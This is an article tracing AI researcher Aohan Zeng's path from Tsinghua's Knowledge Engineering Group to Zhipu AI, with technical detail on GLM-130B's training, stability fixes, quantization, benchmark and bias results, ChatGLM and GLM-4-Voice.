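# Aohan Zeng: from Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group to technical lead of Zhipu AI's GLM models

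## Study at Tsinghua and the move to Zhipu AI: profiles and affiliation notes

Aohan Zeng is an artificial intelligence researcher who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and works on GLM, a family of large language models that the university and the company Zhipu AI developed together. In 2022, while still a student, Zeng co-led the team that built GLM-130B, an openly released model with 130 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Zhipu's technical reports on GLM-4.5 (2025) and GLM-5 (2026) list Zeng as one of a few tech leads.

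Very little biographical information about Zeng is public. Most of it has to be pieced together from footnotes, author lists and account pages, which make sense only with some knowledge of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group and Zhipu AI, the company that grew out of it.

### The laboratory, the company and the name GLM

The laboratory is the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) in Tsinghua's computer science department. Jie Tang, one of its leading professors, received his doctorate there in 2006 and later worked on AMiner, an academic search platform that has served more than 30 million users. According to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), Tang met Zhang Peng and Liu Debing at KEG, and the three founded Zhipu in June 2019. Tang is chief scientist, Zhang is chief executive and Liu is chairman. *Zhipu AI*, a company history on a personal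 website, lists only Tang and Zhang as founders and Tang as chairman. Caixin's version is safer, at least for now, because Liu signed as chairman of the board in a June 2026 stock exchange filing by Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026), Zhipu's legal name.

Zhipu, which uses the brand Z.ai abroad, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. Shortly before the listing, Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that the offer price valued the company at HK$51.8 billion. By 22 June 2026, its market value had reached HK$1 trillion. Tang kept a role at Tsinghua University throughout. The computer science department's alumni newsletter lists him as director of a research centre for foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications), opened by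 the university in June 2023.

"GLM" stands for General Language Model. The name first referred to a training method that a KEG team published in 2021. The method removes stretches of text from a passage and trains the model to regenerate the missing words one after another, using the remaining text on both sides of each gap. In KEG's example, the model must restore the words "complete unknown" to the line "Like a complete unknown, like a rolling stone". GPT-style models instead read from left to right and predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Later GLM models adopted that left-to-right design and kept the old name, as systems-analysis.ru's *GLM (Zhipu AI)* recounts, so "GLM" now means a product line more than a technique. Zeng is not one of the 2021 paper's seven authors, but its first author, Zhengxiao Du, and its third, Xiao Liu, later worked with him on GLM-130B.

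### The dated traces

The earliest records of Zeng's research are two papers from March 2021, both listed on the *Aohan Zeng* page of dblp, the standard computer science bibliography. Tang is listed last on both, as a project's senior researcher usually is. Zeng was therefore working with Tang's group by early 2021, though it is unclear whether as an undergraduate or a graduate student.

In an account of the GLM-130B project with a timeline running to 31 July 2022, Tsinghua KEG describes Zeng and Liu as "the student leaders" of the team and gives the laboratory as their affiliation. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which followed in October, lists Tsinghua as Zeng's only affiliation, but notes in a footnote that Zeng, Liu and Du did part of the work while interning at Zhipu.AI, as the company then wrote its name.

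That footnote is the best evidence of how Zeng came to the company, but it dates the internship only roughly. KEG conceived the project in December 2021, so the internship must have overlapped with part of the period between then and the paper. It could have started earlier, and the footnote doesn't rule out that it continued until it became a job.

Neither the papers nor the profiles give Zeng's degrees, years of study or adviser. The page *Aohan Zeng* on CSAuthors, a bibliography site, lists at least 30 papers from 2021 to 2025. It has a category for doctoral theses but lists none by Zeng, which proves little because such databases can omit theses. Co-authorship suggests Tang as the adviser, but it could also have been Yuxiao Dong, another KEG professor, or both. On the page *Aohan Zeng* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, Tang is the most frequent co-author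 with seven papers, followed by Dong with five. Hou, a Tsinghua doctoral student who works on the same models, names both professors as advisers on the homepage *Zhenyu Hou*.

The most useful profile for linking the student to the later company researcher is *Zeng Aohan* on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. The account, with the username Sengxian, belongs to two organisations, Z.ai and THUDM, the name under which the Tsinghua team also released GLM-130B's code. Its paper list runs from one of the March 2021 papers through GLM-130B to GLM-4.5, so it covers both the university and the company. The account gives no start date for either membership, and membership of an organisation there is weaker evidence of affiliation than an employment contract. It puts the surname first, in the Chinese order, but does not give the name in Chinese characters.

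Profiles compiled by software deserve less trust. Rankless' *Aohan Zeng* classifies Zeng as a scholar of molecular biology, computer vision and artificial intelligence, based on two indexed papers out of 28. The biology presumably comes from xTrimoPGLM, a protein language model on which Zeng is one of 15 authors. The ACL Anthology page also lists Xiao Liu twice among Zeng's co-authors, with three papers in one entry and two in the other, though both entries seem to refer to the same person.

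### Student and company researcher at once

The careers of Zeng's colleagues suggest that people often did not move from KEG to Zhipu in a simple sequence of degree, graduation and employment.

Du is the closest parallel, having shared both the internship and the GLM-130B paper. According to Du's homepage, *Zhengxiao Du*, Du began a doctorate under Tang in 2020 and received it in 2025. In January 2023 Du became a tech lead at Zhipu, co-leading the team that handled pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, for its ChatGLM models. Du therefore held a leading role there for about two years before graduating. These dates call for some caution because they come from a copy of the homepage on an unrelated site. The page is also partly out of date, with "PhD Student" still under Du's name despite the finished degree.

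Hou is a doctoral student and KEG member who lists a tech lead role on GLM-5, so a person can hold both positions at once. Yukuo Cen may have followed the more conventional order of finishing the doctorate before taking the job. The GitHub profile cenyk1230 lists a Tsinghua doctorate in 2023 and a post as "AI tech leader" at Zhipu, but gives no start date. The personal website's history of Zhipu describes many early staff as combining the roles of professor, doctoral student and employee. The website is a weak source for a claim about "many", but Tang, Du and Hou fit the pattern.

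Students could also join the laboratory much earlier, as undergraduates. The Tsinghua newsletter profiles Xiao Liu, who enrolled in 2017, joined KEG in the second year through a scheme that places undergraduates in laboratories, and had a conference paper by 2019. Zeng may have followed a similar path to the two papers of March 2021, but no comparable profile of Zeng confirms this.

The projects were also associated with both KEG and Zhipu. According to KEG, GLM-130B came out of a brainstorming meeting at the laboratory, and Zhipu became a sponsor on 26 April 2022, when it provided the 96 servers for the training run. Zhipu later sent a team to help with evaluation. Caixin Global presents the work as part of Zhipu's history, reporting that the company returned to models of more than 100 billion parameters in late 2021, bought used graphics processors from game developers to save money, and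 unveiled GLM-130B in August 2022. In *The GLM LLMs*, a set of conference slides, Dong (2023) credits the models to colleagues "at Tsinghua and Zhipu.AI".

These accounts are compatible if the same people were acting for both institutions, and the internship footnote indicates that three of them were. Zeng may therefore not have joined Zhipu on a single day. Zeng presumably signed a first employment contract, but its date is not public, and it may not have changed what Zeng worked on or with whom. Zeng is documented as a student at KEG by mid-2022, an intern at Zhipu during the GLM-130B project, and a tech lead by the GLM-4.5 report of August 2025.

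### Before GLM-130B: graph software, FastMoE and BaGuaLu

Zeng's publications before GLM-130B concern software and computing systems more than language. CogDL, from March 2021, is a toolkit for deep learning on graphs, which are networks of connected items such as papers that cite one another. Researchers in that field tended to release each new method with its own code and data preparation, which made fair comparison slow. CogDL provides a common interface to a collection of methods and datasets. Cen is the first author, Hou is the second, and Zeng is seventh of 14. The 2023 conference version lists 18 authors, with Zeng ninth. The 2021 list also includes a Peng Zhang, who is probably Zhipu's chief executive. If so, Zeng was already publishing with the company's management more than a year before GLM-130B.

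FastMoE, from the same month, matters more for what came later. The letters stand for "mixture of experts", a way of making a model larger without making each step of its work proportionally more expensive. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with a set of parallel sub-networks, the experts, and adds a small gate that scores the experts for each token and picks the best one or few. If $x$ is the token's internal representation, $E_i$ the $i$-th expert, $g_i(x)$ the weight the gate assigns to it and $T(x)$ the small set of chosen experts, the layer's output is

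$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

Adding experts increases the number of parameters, while the computation per token depends mainly on how many experts the gate selects. KEG's WuDao model of 2021 started as a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and grew to 1.75 trillion with the addition of 480 experts.

The engineering is difficult because so many experts do not fit on one processor. The system has to spread them over many machines, send each token to the machines that hold its experts, and bring the results back, while keeping the work balanced across processors. Google had built such systems around its own chips and software. FastMoE brought the technique to ordinary graphics processors and to PyTorch, the open programming framework that most academic groups use. Its six authors are, in order, Jiaao He, Jiezhong Qiu, Zeng, Zhilin Yang, Jidong Zhai and Tang. Being third of six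 on a systems paper suggests that Zeng did a substantial part of the work, though author order alone doesn't show which part.

KEG chose a dense design for GLM-130B because it believed that mixture-of-experts models performed worse than dense models of the same size, but it planned to extend GLM-130B later with FastMoE and its successor FasterMoE. Zhipu's main models eventually moved to mixture of experts, so the technique in Zeng's early paper became central to the product line that Zeng later helped to lead, though this does not show that Zeng brought about the change.

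BaGuaLu, which appeared at a parallel programming conference in April 2022, describes training large models on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. The "brain scale" models in its title have roughly as many parameters as a human brain has connections between nerve cells. Software written for NVIDIA's processors does not run on Sunway's without changes, so the team had to adapt the calculations to the chip and divide the model and data among the cores. Zixuan Ma and Jiaao He are listed first among the 25 authors, and Zhai and Wenguang Chen last. Zeng is fifteenth, a position from which one can infer little more than that Zeng took part.

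The BaGuaLu paper is more informative about Zeng's connections. When the first attempts to train GLM-130B ran into hardware failures and software bugs in early 2022, KEG got help from PACMAN, a Tsinghua parallel computing group. KEG credits five PACMAN members on the project, and all five co-wrote BaGuaLu. Two of them, Jiaao He and Jidong Zhai, had written FastMoE with Zeng in 2021, before the project began. By March 2022 the GLM-130B team was adapting its own training code to several kinds of processor, including Sunway's. BaGuaLu came out while the team was still preparing its main training run, which started in May.

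### What each kind of record can establish

Profiles and affiliation notes are good evidence that Zeng belonged to both KEG and Zhipu. They only occasionally give dates, so they are poor evidence of when Zeng moved from one to the other.

Author lists show who worked on a paper. The order of names carries some information on a short paper like FastMoE, but almost none in the middle of a list of 25. Ordering conventions also vary. The 2024 overview paper on the ChatGLM models lists names alphabetically by given name, so "Aohan" comes first regardless of Zeng's contribution.

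Establishing which tasks Zeng did requires a contribution statement, the part of a paper where a team sets out who did what. GLM-130B includes one, which is the team's own account, though every co-author had the chance to object to it. The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 reports instead list people's roles, with titles such as "tech lead". Such a title is evidence of responsibility within the team, but neither report defines it, and it doesn't show which decisions or results were Zeng's.

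## GLM-130B: a contribution statement that lists Zeng's tasks

The contribution statement in the GLM-130B paper is the most detailed public account of what Zeng has worked on. It divides the project into 19 tasks, from preparing data to writing the paper, and lists Zeng under 14 of them and Xiao Liu, the other student leader, under nine. The table shows Zeng's tasks, with names in their original order.

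| Task | People credited |
|---|---|
| Implementing the model in code | Zeng, Du |
| Model architecture | Zeng, Liu, Du, Lai |
| Training stability | Zeng, Liu, Ding |
| Splitting the work across processors | Zeng, Ma, He, Sun |
| Running and monitoring the training | Zeng, Liu |
| Validating the model's performance | Zeng |
| Evaluation framework | Zeng, Du |
| Language modelling tests | Zeng |
| Knowledge and reasoning tests (MMLU, BIG-bench) | Zeng |
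| Chinese-language tests | Liu, Zeng |
| Ethical evaluation | Xu, Zeng, Liu, Wang |
| Compressing the model to 4 bits | Zeng, Wang, Liu, Lai |
| Making the finished model run faster | Wang, Zeng |
| Writing the appendix | Liu, Zeng, Du |

Zeng is listed first on ten of these tasks and alone on three. The team doesn't explain the order of names, so being listed first is only weak evidence of having done the most work.

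Ming Ding and Wendi Zheng processed the main body of training text, and Liu and Xiao Xia prepared a smaller set of instruction data. Liu, Jifan Yu and Weng Lam Tam evaluated rival models. Four people, including Guoyang Zeng (a different Zeng), worked on running the model with very little hardware, and eight built the demonstration site and programming interface. Liu, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang wrote the main text. Tang led the project overall and was one of its six technical advisers, so Aohan Zeng and Liu led the student team under him.

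A footnote describes Zeng and Liu as equal contributors, and the task list suggests how they divided the work. Both worked on the architecture, the stability problems and the training run. Liu also handled the instruction data and contributed to all of the writing, while Zeng did more of the code and most of the testing.

The statement is weaker evidence because it appears in an appendix that Zeng helped to write, so it is partly a self-description. Other sources are consistent with it. In an August 2022 post, Tsinghua KEG thanked Zeng and Liu for "many sleepless nights" spent keeping the project alive. The Chinese version of the post gives Zeng's name as 曾奥涵. In a copy of the project's code on OpenI, a Chinese platform for AI projects, Zeng made the latest change to the folder that logs each restart of the training.

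### From December 2021 to July 2022

KEG started the project because GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, was closed to most people and, in KEG's view, supported only English. KEG wanted an open model of comparable quality in both English and Chinese that anyone with a single suitable server could run. At first, no organisation would pay for such a large model if the team was going to give it away.

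The first attempt, in January 2022, used a small number of sponsored graphics processors. Hardware failed so often that the team had to test the machines before each run. Training also used more memory and ran more slowly than the team had expected. The team still lacked the computing power for the full run, so in March it tried chips from Sunway and NVIDIA, Huawei's Ascend 910 and Hygon's DCU. It eventually got the code running on all four.

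Some of the faults were the team's own and hard to spot. In April, after a week-long trial failed, the team found that different parts of the system were reading their data in different orders, so the model had been receiving passages paired with the wrong answers. The paper records more than 30 failed preliminary trials at this scale.

Zhipu's sponsorship gave the team 60 days on the company's servers, each with eight NVIDIA A100 processors. Training began on 6 May and ended on 3 July, after the model had processed 400 billion tokens, about half in each language. The run used 442 megawatt-hours of electricity.

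Using all 768 processors (96 servers of eight) efficiently was one of Zeng's tasks. The team divided the model's 70 layers into eight consecutive stages and split the calculations within each layer four ways, so one copy of the model occupied 32 processors. Twenty-four copies then worked on different text at the same time. The drawback of stages is that the later ones have nothing to do at the start of each round, and the earlier ones have to wait at some point too. If there are $p$ stages and each copy cuts its share of the data into $m$ pieces, the idle share of the time is

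$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}.$$

With $p = 8$ and $m = 176$, this comes to 7/183, or 3.8%.

### Blank infilling in practice

The team trained GLM-130B mainly with blank infilling, the gap-filling method KEG introduced in 2021. In 30% of the training sequences, the team removed short stretches, three tokens long on average, that added up to 15% of the text. In the other 70%, it kept the opening and removed everything after a random point, which is closer to ordinary text generation.

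GLM-130B can use later words to interpret earlier ones, even when the gap it has to fill is at the end. This advantage showed on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. GLM-130B got 80.2% right. When the team restricted the model to reading from left to right, it did about as well as GPT-3.

### Loss spikes and how the team controlled them

The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and it should fall during training. In models of this size it sometimes jumps instead. Training recovers from some of these spikes, but others ruin the run. The team spent months looking for the causes, and Zeng, Liu and Ding share the credit for this work.

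One cause was the number format. The team did most calculations with 16-bit numbers, which save memory and time but cannot hold a value above 65,504. As the model grew, its attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on each of the others, exceeded that limit. Another 16-bit format has a much wider range, but it took about 15% more memory in the team's experiments and didn't work on some older processors. The team therefore kept the first format and moved only the sensitive step to 32 bits. According to Dong, the program computes the scores divided by a constant, so that they stay within the 16-bit range, then converts them to 32 bits and multiplies them by the constant.

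Values could also grow from layer to layer. Here the team adopted DeepNorm, which Hongyu Wang and colleagues had published earlier in 2022. If $x$ is what a layer receives and $F(x)$ is what the layer computes from it, DeepNorm passes on

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(c\,x + F(x)), \qquad c = \sqrt{2N},$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard range. For GLM-130B's 70 layers, $c$ is about 11.8. Each layer therefore makes only a small change to what it receives, and the rescaling stops the total from growing. The main text gives DeepNorm much of the credit for stability, but the project's timeline is messier. Training still failed after the switch to DeepNorm, and the timeline records success only once the team computed attention in 32 bits. Probably the model needed both.

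The last problem was in the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Training adjusts every parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the loss. Early in training, the embedding layer's gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and a jump in the gradients tended to come a few steps before a collapse. The team's remedy was "embedding gradient shrink". It replaces each embedding value $w$ with

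$$\tilde{w} = \alpha\,w + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{detach}(w),$$

where "detach" passes on the value but tells the program to treat it as a constant when working out gradients.

Suppose that $w = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The model then uses $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2$, exactly as before. But only the first term contributes to the gradient, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{w}},$$

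where $L$ is the loss. If the gradient arriving from the rest of the model is 50, the embedding value gets 5. Nothing changes in the model's predictions at that step, while the gradient falls to a tenth.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ most of the spikes disappeared. The final run still diverged three times at a late stage, and shrinking the gradient further helped each time. Ding had already used this method in CogView, a 2021 image-generating model. The team's contribution was finding a combination of existing methods that kept training stable at 130 billion parameters, and Zeng's credit for stability presumably covers this work.

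### Fitting the model on cheaper machines

The team chose the model's size to fit on one A100 server of the kind Zhipu provided. Each parameter is a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so 130 billion parameters take 260 GB. The server has eight processors with 40 GB each, or 320 GB in total, which leaves some room for the calculations. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have needed 350 GB.

Few university groups owned such a server, so the team also compressed the model by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the parameters take 65 GB. That fits on four RTX 3090 consumer cards with 24 GB each (96 GB in total), or on eight older RTX 2080 Ti cards with 11 GB each (88 GB). The paper gives the actual requirement as 70 GB, presumably because the team left the embeddings and a few other parts at 16 bits.

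The method is simple rounding. For a row of parameters, the program divides the largest absolute value by 7 to get a step size, then stores each parameter as a whole number of steps. If the largest value is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and the program stores 0.32 as 3 steps, or 0.3. But if the row also contains a single value of 7, the step becomes 1 and 0.32 rounds to zero. A few extreme values can therefore make the rest of the row inaccurate.

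GLM-130B had fewer of these extremes in its parameters than BLOOM-176B, an open GPT-style model of similar size. At 4 bits, its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 80.2% to 79.5%, while BLOOM's fell from 64.4% to at best 48.3%. The team attributed the difference to GLM's training objective. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differed in architecture and training data, and the team did not test it by training two models that differed only in their objective.

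Zihan Wang and Zeng also worked on speed. Rewriting the software in C++ took two months, and the rewritten version generated text seven to eight times faster than the standard version of BLOOM on the same server. Both the models and the software differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

### The results in 2022

Zeng and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023. They mainly compared GLM-130B with GPT-3, then about two years old, and with PaLM, a Google model four times its size.

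| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 175B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 80.2 | 76.2 | 77.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.8 | 43.9 | not given |
| BIG-bench-lite (24 varied tasks), no worked examples | 13.31 | 4.35 | 8.05 |
| BIG-bench-lite, one worked example | 14.91 | 11.34 | 37.77 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 11.7 | 14.6 | 21.2 |

These were good but uneven results for an open model in 2022. The lead on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, was under one point. GLM-130B hardly improved when given one worked example, while PaLM improved enormously. The team suspected that GLM-130B's factual recall was weak because it had been trained on only 200 billion tokens of English. In Chinese, it beat ERNIE Titan 3.0, a model twice its size, on all 12 datasets the team tested.

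KEG's English post puts the LAMBADA lead over GPT-3 at 5.0%, while the Chinese version has 4.0%. The raw scores support the Chinese figure.

The instruction data, which made up 5% of the training tokens, is a more serious complication. It came from 74 datasets of tasks such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. GLM-130B was therefore deliberately trained on some kinds of task that appeared in GPT-3's training data only by chance. This could have a very large effect on scores. On MNLI, a dataset of the second kind, GLM-130B scored 85.7% without having been trained on that dataset, against 36.0% for Meta's OPT-175B. The team attached a disclaimer to this result because GLM-130B had been trained on other datasets of the same kind.

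The team also mistakenly included in this data the datasets that one collection's creators had reserved for testing. It had meant to use only the collection's training portion. It corrected the error around step 23,000, roughly halfway through the run (judging by the batch size), and noted in the timeline that the model "does not forget" what it had already learned.

For its main English results, the team left out datasets that it considered too close to the instruction data. That seems a reasonable precaution, and there is some evidence that the main results don't depend on the instruction data. In an experiment with a 10-billion-parameter GLM, the training objective accounted for 73% of the improvement on LAMBADA and 90% on MMLU. The Chinese results are harder to interpret because the team excluded no Chinese datasets. It reasoned that the instruction data was all in English, but practice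 on similar English tasks probably helped.

The 400 billion training tokens were also too few. KEG estimated at the time that a model of this size should be trained on about 4 trillion, and *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on one of its successors, gives a figure of 23 trillion.

### Bias, toxicity and misuse

Yifan Xu, Zeng, Liu and Wang ran four tests of bias and toxicity, all in English. The first, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 would mean no overall leaning. GLM-130B scored 65.8, GPT-3 67.2 and OPT-175B 69.5. The gap was widest on sexual orientation (60.7 against GPT-3's 76.2), but GLM-130B did worse than both other models on nationality and matched GPT-3 on religion.

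In StereoSet, a model chooses among a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. GLM-130B preferred the stereotype 57.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% for GPT-3. Its lead on the combined score was much larger, at 73.5 to 60.8, but that score also rewards a model for rejecting the irrelevant option. More than half of the lead comes from GLM-130B rejecting that option more often, rather than from weaker stereotypes.

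The third test, ETHOS, measures how well a model recognises hate speech. Given no examples, GLM-130B scored 68.8 out of 100 and OPT-175B scored 66.7; given one example, they scored 79.1 and 71.3. For the fourth test, RealToxicityPrompts, the team had the model continue each of 10,000 text openings 25 times and used Google's Perspective tool to rate the toxicity of the first full sentence of each continuation. GLM-130B produced less toxic text than GPT-3 at every level of toxicity in the opening, though both models produced more toxic text when the openings were more toxic.

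The team suggested that training the model in two languages may have weakened its American stereotypes. It also acknowledged that the model might have specifically Chinese biases, for which no tests existed. The lack of tests is a large gap because half the training text was Chinese.

The four tests reveal little about deliberate misuse because they measure what a model tends to produce or can recognise. Someone who wants a fraudulent sales script will ask for one, and can retrain an open model on examples if it does badly. The paper names telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and personal harassment as possible uses, but the team did not test how much GLM-130B would help with any of them. The team's safeguard was a licence in which applicants promised not to use the model for harm, which is hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the parameters.

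The team argued for releasing the model anyway because secrecy would not prevent harm either. Governments and large companies could already afford such models, and nothing guaranteed that they would use them well. With open parameters, outside researchers could study a model's flaws and develop defences, such as ways to detect machine-written text. There was certainly demand, since Dong counted research requests from about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries by March 2023. But the argument depends on defenders gaining more from access than abusers do, and the paper has no evidence on this. The argument appears in both the main paper and the appendix that Liu, Zeng and Du wrote, so it carries Zeng's name, but as the team's position.

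## From ChatGLM to GLM-4-Voice: what the author lists show

*ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu et al., 2024), the main report on the ChatGLM models, lists its 57 authors alphabetically by first name, which puts Aohan Zeng first, Jie Tang 17th and Zhengxiao Du 55th. Other papers tend to cite such a report under its first author's name, so it's easy to mistake for Zeng's own project.

### From predicting text to using tools

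GLM-130B could only continue a text. To turn it into an assistant, the team trained it on example requests paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The developers wrote most of the first examples themselves. They also began experimenting with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. The chat version went online on 14 March 2023. On the same day, the team released ChatGLM-6B, a 6.2-billion-parameter model that could run on a consumer graphics card. It attracted far more attention than they had expected.

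Two more generations followed in June and October 2023, and the October version could call outside functions and run code. GLM-4, released in January 2024, was trained on about ten trillion tokens, 25 times as many as GLM-130B. Its All Tools version decides when to use a web browser, a Python interpreter or an image generator. For instance, if a user asks for the average growth of the world's population since 2000, the model looks up the figures and writes a short program to calculate the average.

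The small open models' score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 1.5% in March 2023 to 84.0% in June 2024. The largest GLM-4 scored 83.3% on the MMLU exam questions, against 86.4% for the original GPT-4. All Tools did better than GPT-4's web version at finding information online (78.1% against 67.1%) and slightly worse at competition maths with Python (63.6% against 65.0%). Zhipu has replaced GLM-4 since these 2024 results, first with GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and then with GLM-5 in 2026.

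The report has a short section on safety. The team removed blacklisted web pages and text with sensitive keywords from the pre-training data, and checked each fine-tuning example for risks. A red team kept testing GLM-4 by trying to provoke unsafe answers, and annotators rewrote the harmful answers for further training. The report gives no figures for how often the red team succeeded.

It does give scores on SafetyBench, which covers seven areas such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. GLM-4 scored 87.2 overall, close to Claude 3 Opus (87.5) and behind three versions of GPT-4 (87.9 to 89.7). On unfairness and bias, it trailed all three GPT-4 versions by at least seven points. Zeng and colleagues say GLM-4 most needed to improve on physical health, but there it trailed the best GPT-4 version by 4.4 points and beat the other two. The team used a version of the test without highly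 sensitive questions, because the companies' own filters might have blocked them. This made the comparison fairer but left out the questions on which a safety test is probably most useful.

### GLM-4-Voice

The speech papers are better evidence of Zeng's role than the ChatGLM report because they mark equal contributors. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that listens and speaks in Chinese and English. Of its eight authors, Zeng and Du are marked as equal contributors, Mingdao Liu is third, and Yuxiao Dong and Tang are last. Much of the method comes from a companion paper presented at ICLR 2025, *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data* (2024), which marks Zeng, Du and Liu as equal contributors. Unlike the GLM-130B statement, neither paper lists who did which tasks, so they show at most that Zeng was one of two or three main contributors.

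Most voice assistants of the time used one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read the reply aloud. Each step added delay, and the first lost the speaker's tone. GLM-4-Voice instead treats speech as another kind of token that the language model can read and produce.

The tokenizer, which converts sound into tokens, started as Whisper, a speech recognition model. Whisper's encoder represents each second of sound as 50 lists of numbers. The team averaged these in groups of four, leaving 12.5 a second, and replaced each average with the nearest entry in a codebook of 16,384 such lists. The entry's number is the token. The team then trained the altered Whisper to transcribe speech from the tokens alone, so the tokens had to retain the words.

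Since 16,384 is $2^{14}$, choosing one entry takes 14 bits. The bit rate is therefore

$$12.5 \times \log_2 16{,}384 = 12.5 \times 14 = 175 \text{ bits per second}.$$

Moshi, a voice model from the French laboratory Kyutai, also divides speech into 12.5 steps a second but uses 1,100 bits a second, because it stacks several tokens at each step. When the team turned each model's tokens back into sound and transcribed the result, about 8.4% of the words were wrong for each. GLM-4-Voice's output sounded more natural by an automatic measure but was less faithful to the original recording, as one would expect from a tokenizer that keeps the words and discards much of the voice. Halving the rate again, to 6.25 tokens a second, raised the share of wrong words to 14.4%, so the team stopped at 12.5.

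### Speech data without recordings

There is far less recorded speech than text to train on. One large public collection has 400,000 hours of speech, or 36 billion tokens at 25 a second, while a single text collection has 15 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Spirit-LM, was trained on passages that mixed speech and text so that what it learned from text would carry over to speech. But this required recordings with matching transcripts, which are even scarcer.

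The method in the companion paper does not need the recordings. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to convert text directly into speech tokens, without producing any sound. They then used it to replace short stretches of ordinary web documents, about 30% of the text, with speech tokens. In one example, a biography of the trader Eugene Van Reed, 53 speech tokens replace an opening clause about his first journey to Japan, and the text resumes with the year 1859. To predict what follows, the model has to draw on both text and speech tokens. This resembles the blank infilling of GLM-130B, except that speech tokens fill the gaps and the model reads from left to right.

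The method produced 600 billion tokens. When the team turned the English speech passages into sound and transcribed them, 11.6% of the words were wrong, partly because web text contains a lot that is hard to read aloud. Training on these tokens still greatly improved the nine-billion-parameter model's spoken answers on Llama Questions, a set of spoken factual questions. It got 50.7% right with all of them, 37.0% with 100 billion and 2.3% with none. The team removed the mixed data without replacing it, so the weaker models also had less training overall. I doubt that explains most of the gap, though, and removing the real recordings from a smaller model only lowered its score from 18.3% to 17.7%.

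Other researchers also studied mixed data. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) examines how such models improve with size, using training data split equally between speech, text and a mixture of the two.

### Speaking while still writing the answer

This pre-training started from a nine-billion-parameter GLM-4 model and used a trillion tokens in all. Afterwards, the model still answered spoken questions more accurately in text than in speech. The table gives the percentage of these questions that it and Moshi answered correctly.

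| Test | GLM-4-Voice, spoken answer | Moshi, spoken answer | GLM-4-Voice, text answer | Moshi, text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 15.9 | 9.2 | 32.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama Questions | 50.7 | 21.0 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
| TriviaQA | 26.5 | 7.3 | 39.1 | 22.8 |

The finished chatbot therefore writes its answer in text and uses the text to guide its speech. Writing the whole answer first would leave the user waiting, so the model alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, always keeping the text ahead of the voice. The program that produces the sound can start after ten speech tokens, or 0.8 seconds of audio, so the user hears something once the model has generated 23 tokens. Each round of 39 tokens yields about 2.1 seconds of speech, so the model must generate roughly 19 tokens a second to avoid pausing.

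The team compared the chatbot with four others, using GPT-4o to grade transcripts of the answers. GLM-4-Voice scored 5.4 out of 10 on general questions, while the best rival, Llama-Omni, scored 3.5. On factual questions, GLM-4-Voice got 52% right, compared with 39% for Llama-Omni and 36% for Moshi. An earlier chatbot with the same pre-training, described in the companion paper, had scored 3.7 on general questions, so much of the lead seems to come from better conversation data in the final stage of training.

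GLM-4-Voice sometimes answered English questions in Chinese, and the team blocked this for the comparison. The rivals also had different underlying language models, so the results don't isolate the effect of the speech methods. Zeng and colleagues present control over emotion, speed and dialect as a main feature, but none of their tests measures it. It isn't clear which model, if any, directly replaced GLM-4-Voice. GLM-4.5 succeeded GLM-4 as a language model, and CSAuthors lists no later speech paper by Zeng up to November 2025.

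### Training models to act as agents

Zeng had worked with Liu before the speech project. In *AgentTuning* (2023), Zeng, Liu and colleagues tried to make open models better agents, meaning systems that carry out a task in steps and react to the result of each one. Zeng is the first of seven authors and shares equal credit with Liu and Rui Lu. dblp also lists a January 2024 paper on generating parts of an answer in parallel, with Liu as first author and Zeng as second.

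For AgentTuning, the team mostly had GPT-4 attempt tasks in six settings, including a simulated household, an online shop and a database, and recorded its reasoning and actions. The team kept almost only attempts that fully succeeded, which left 1,866 records from more than 35,000 task instructions. It then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on a mixture of these records (20%) and ordinary conversations (80%).

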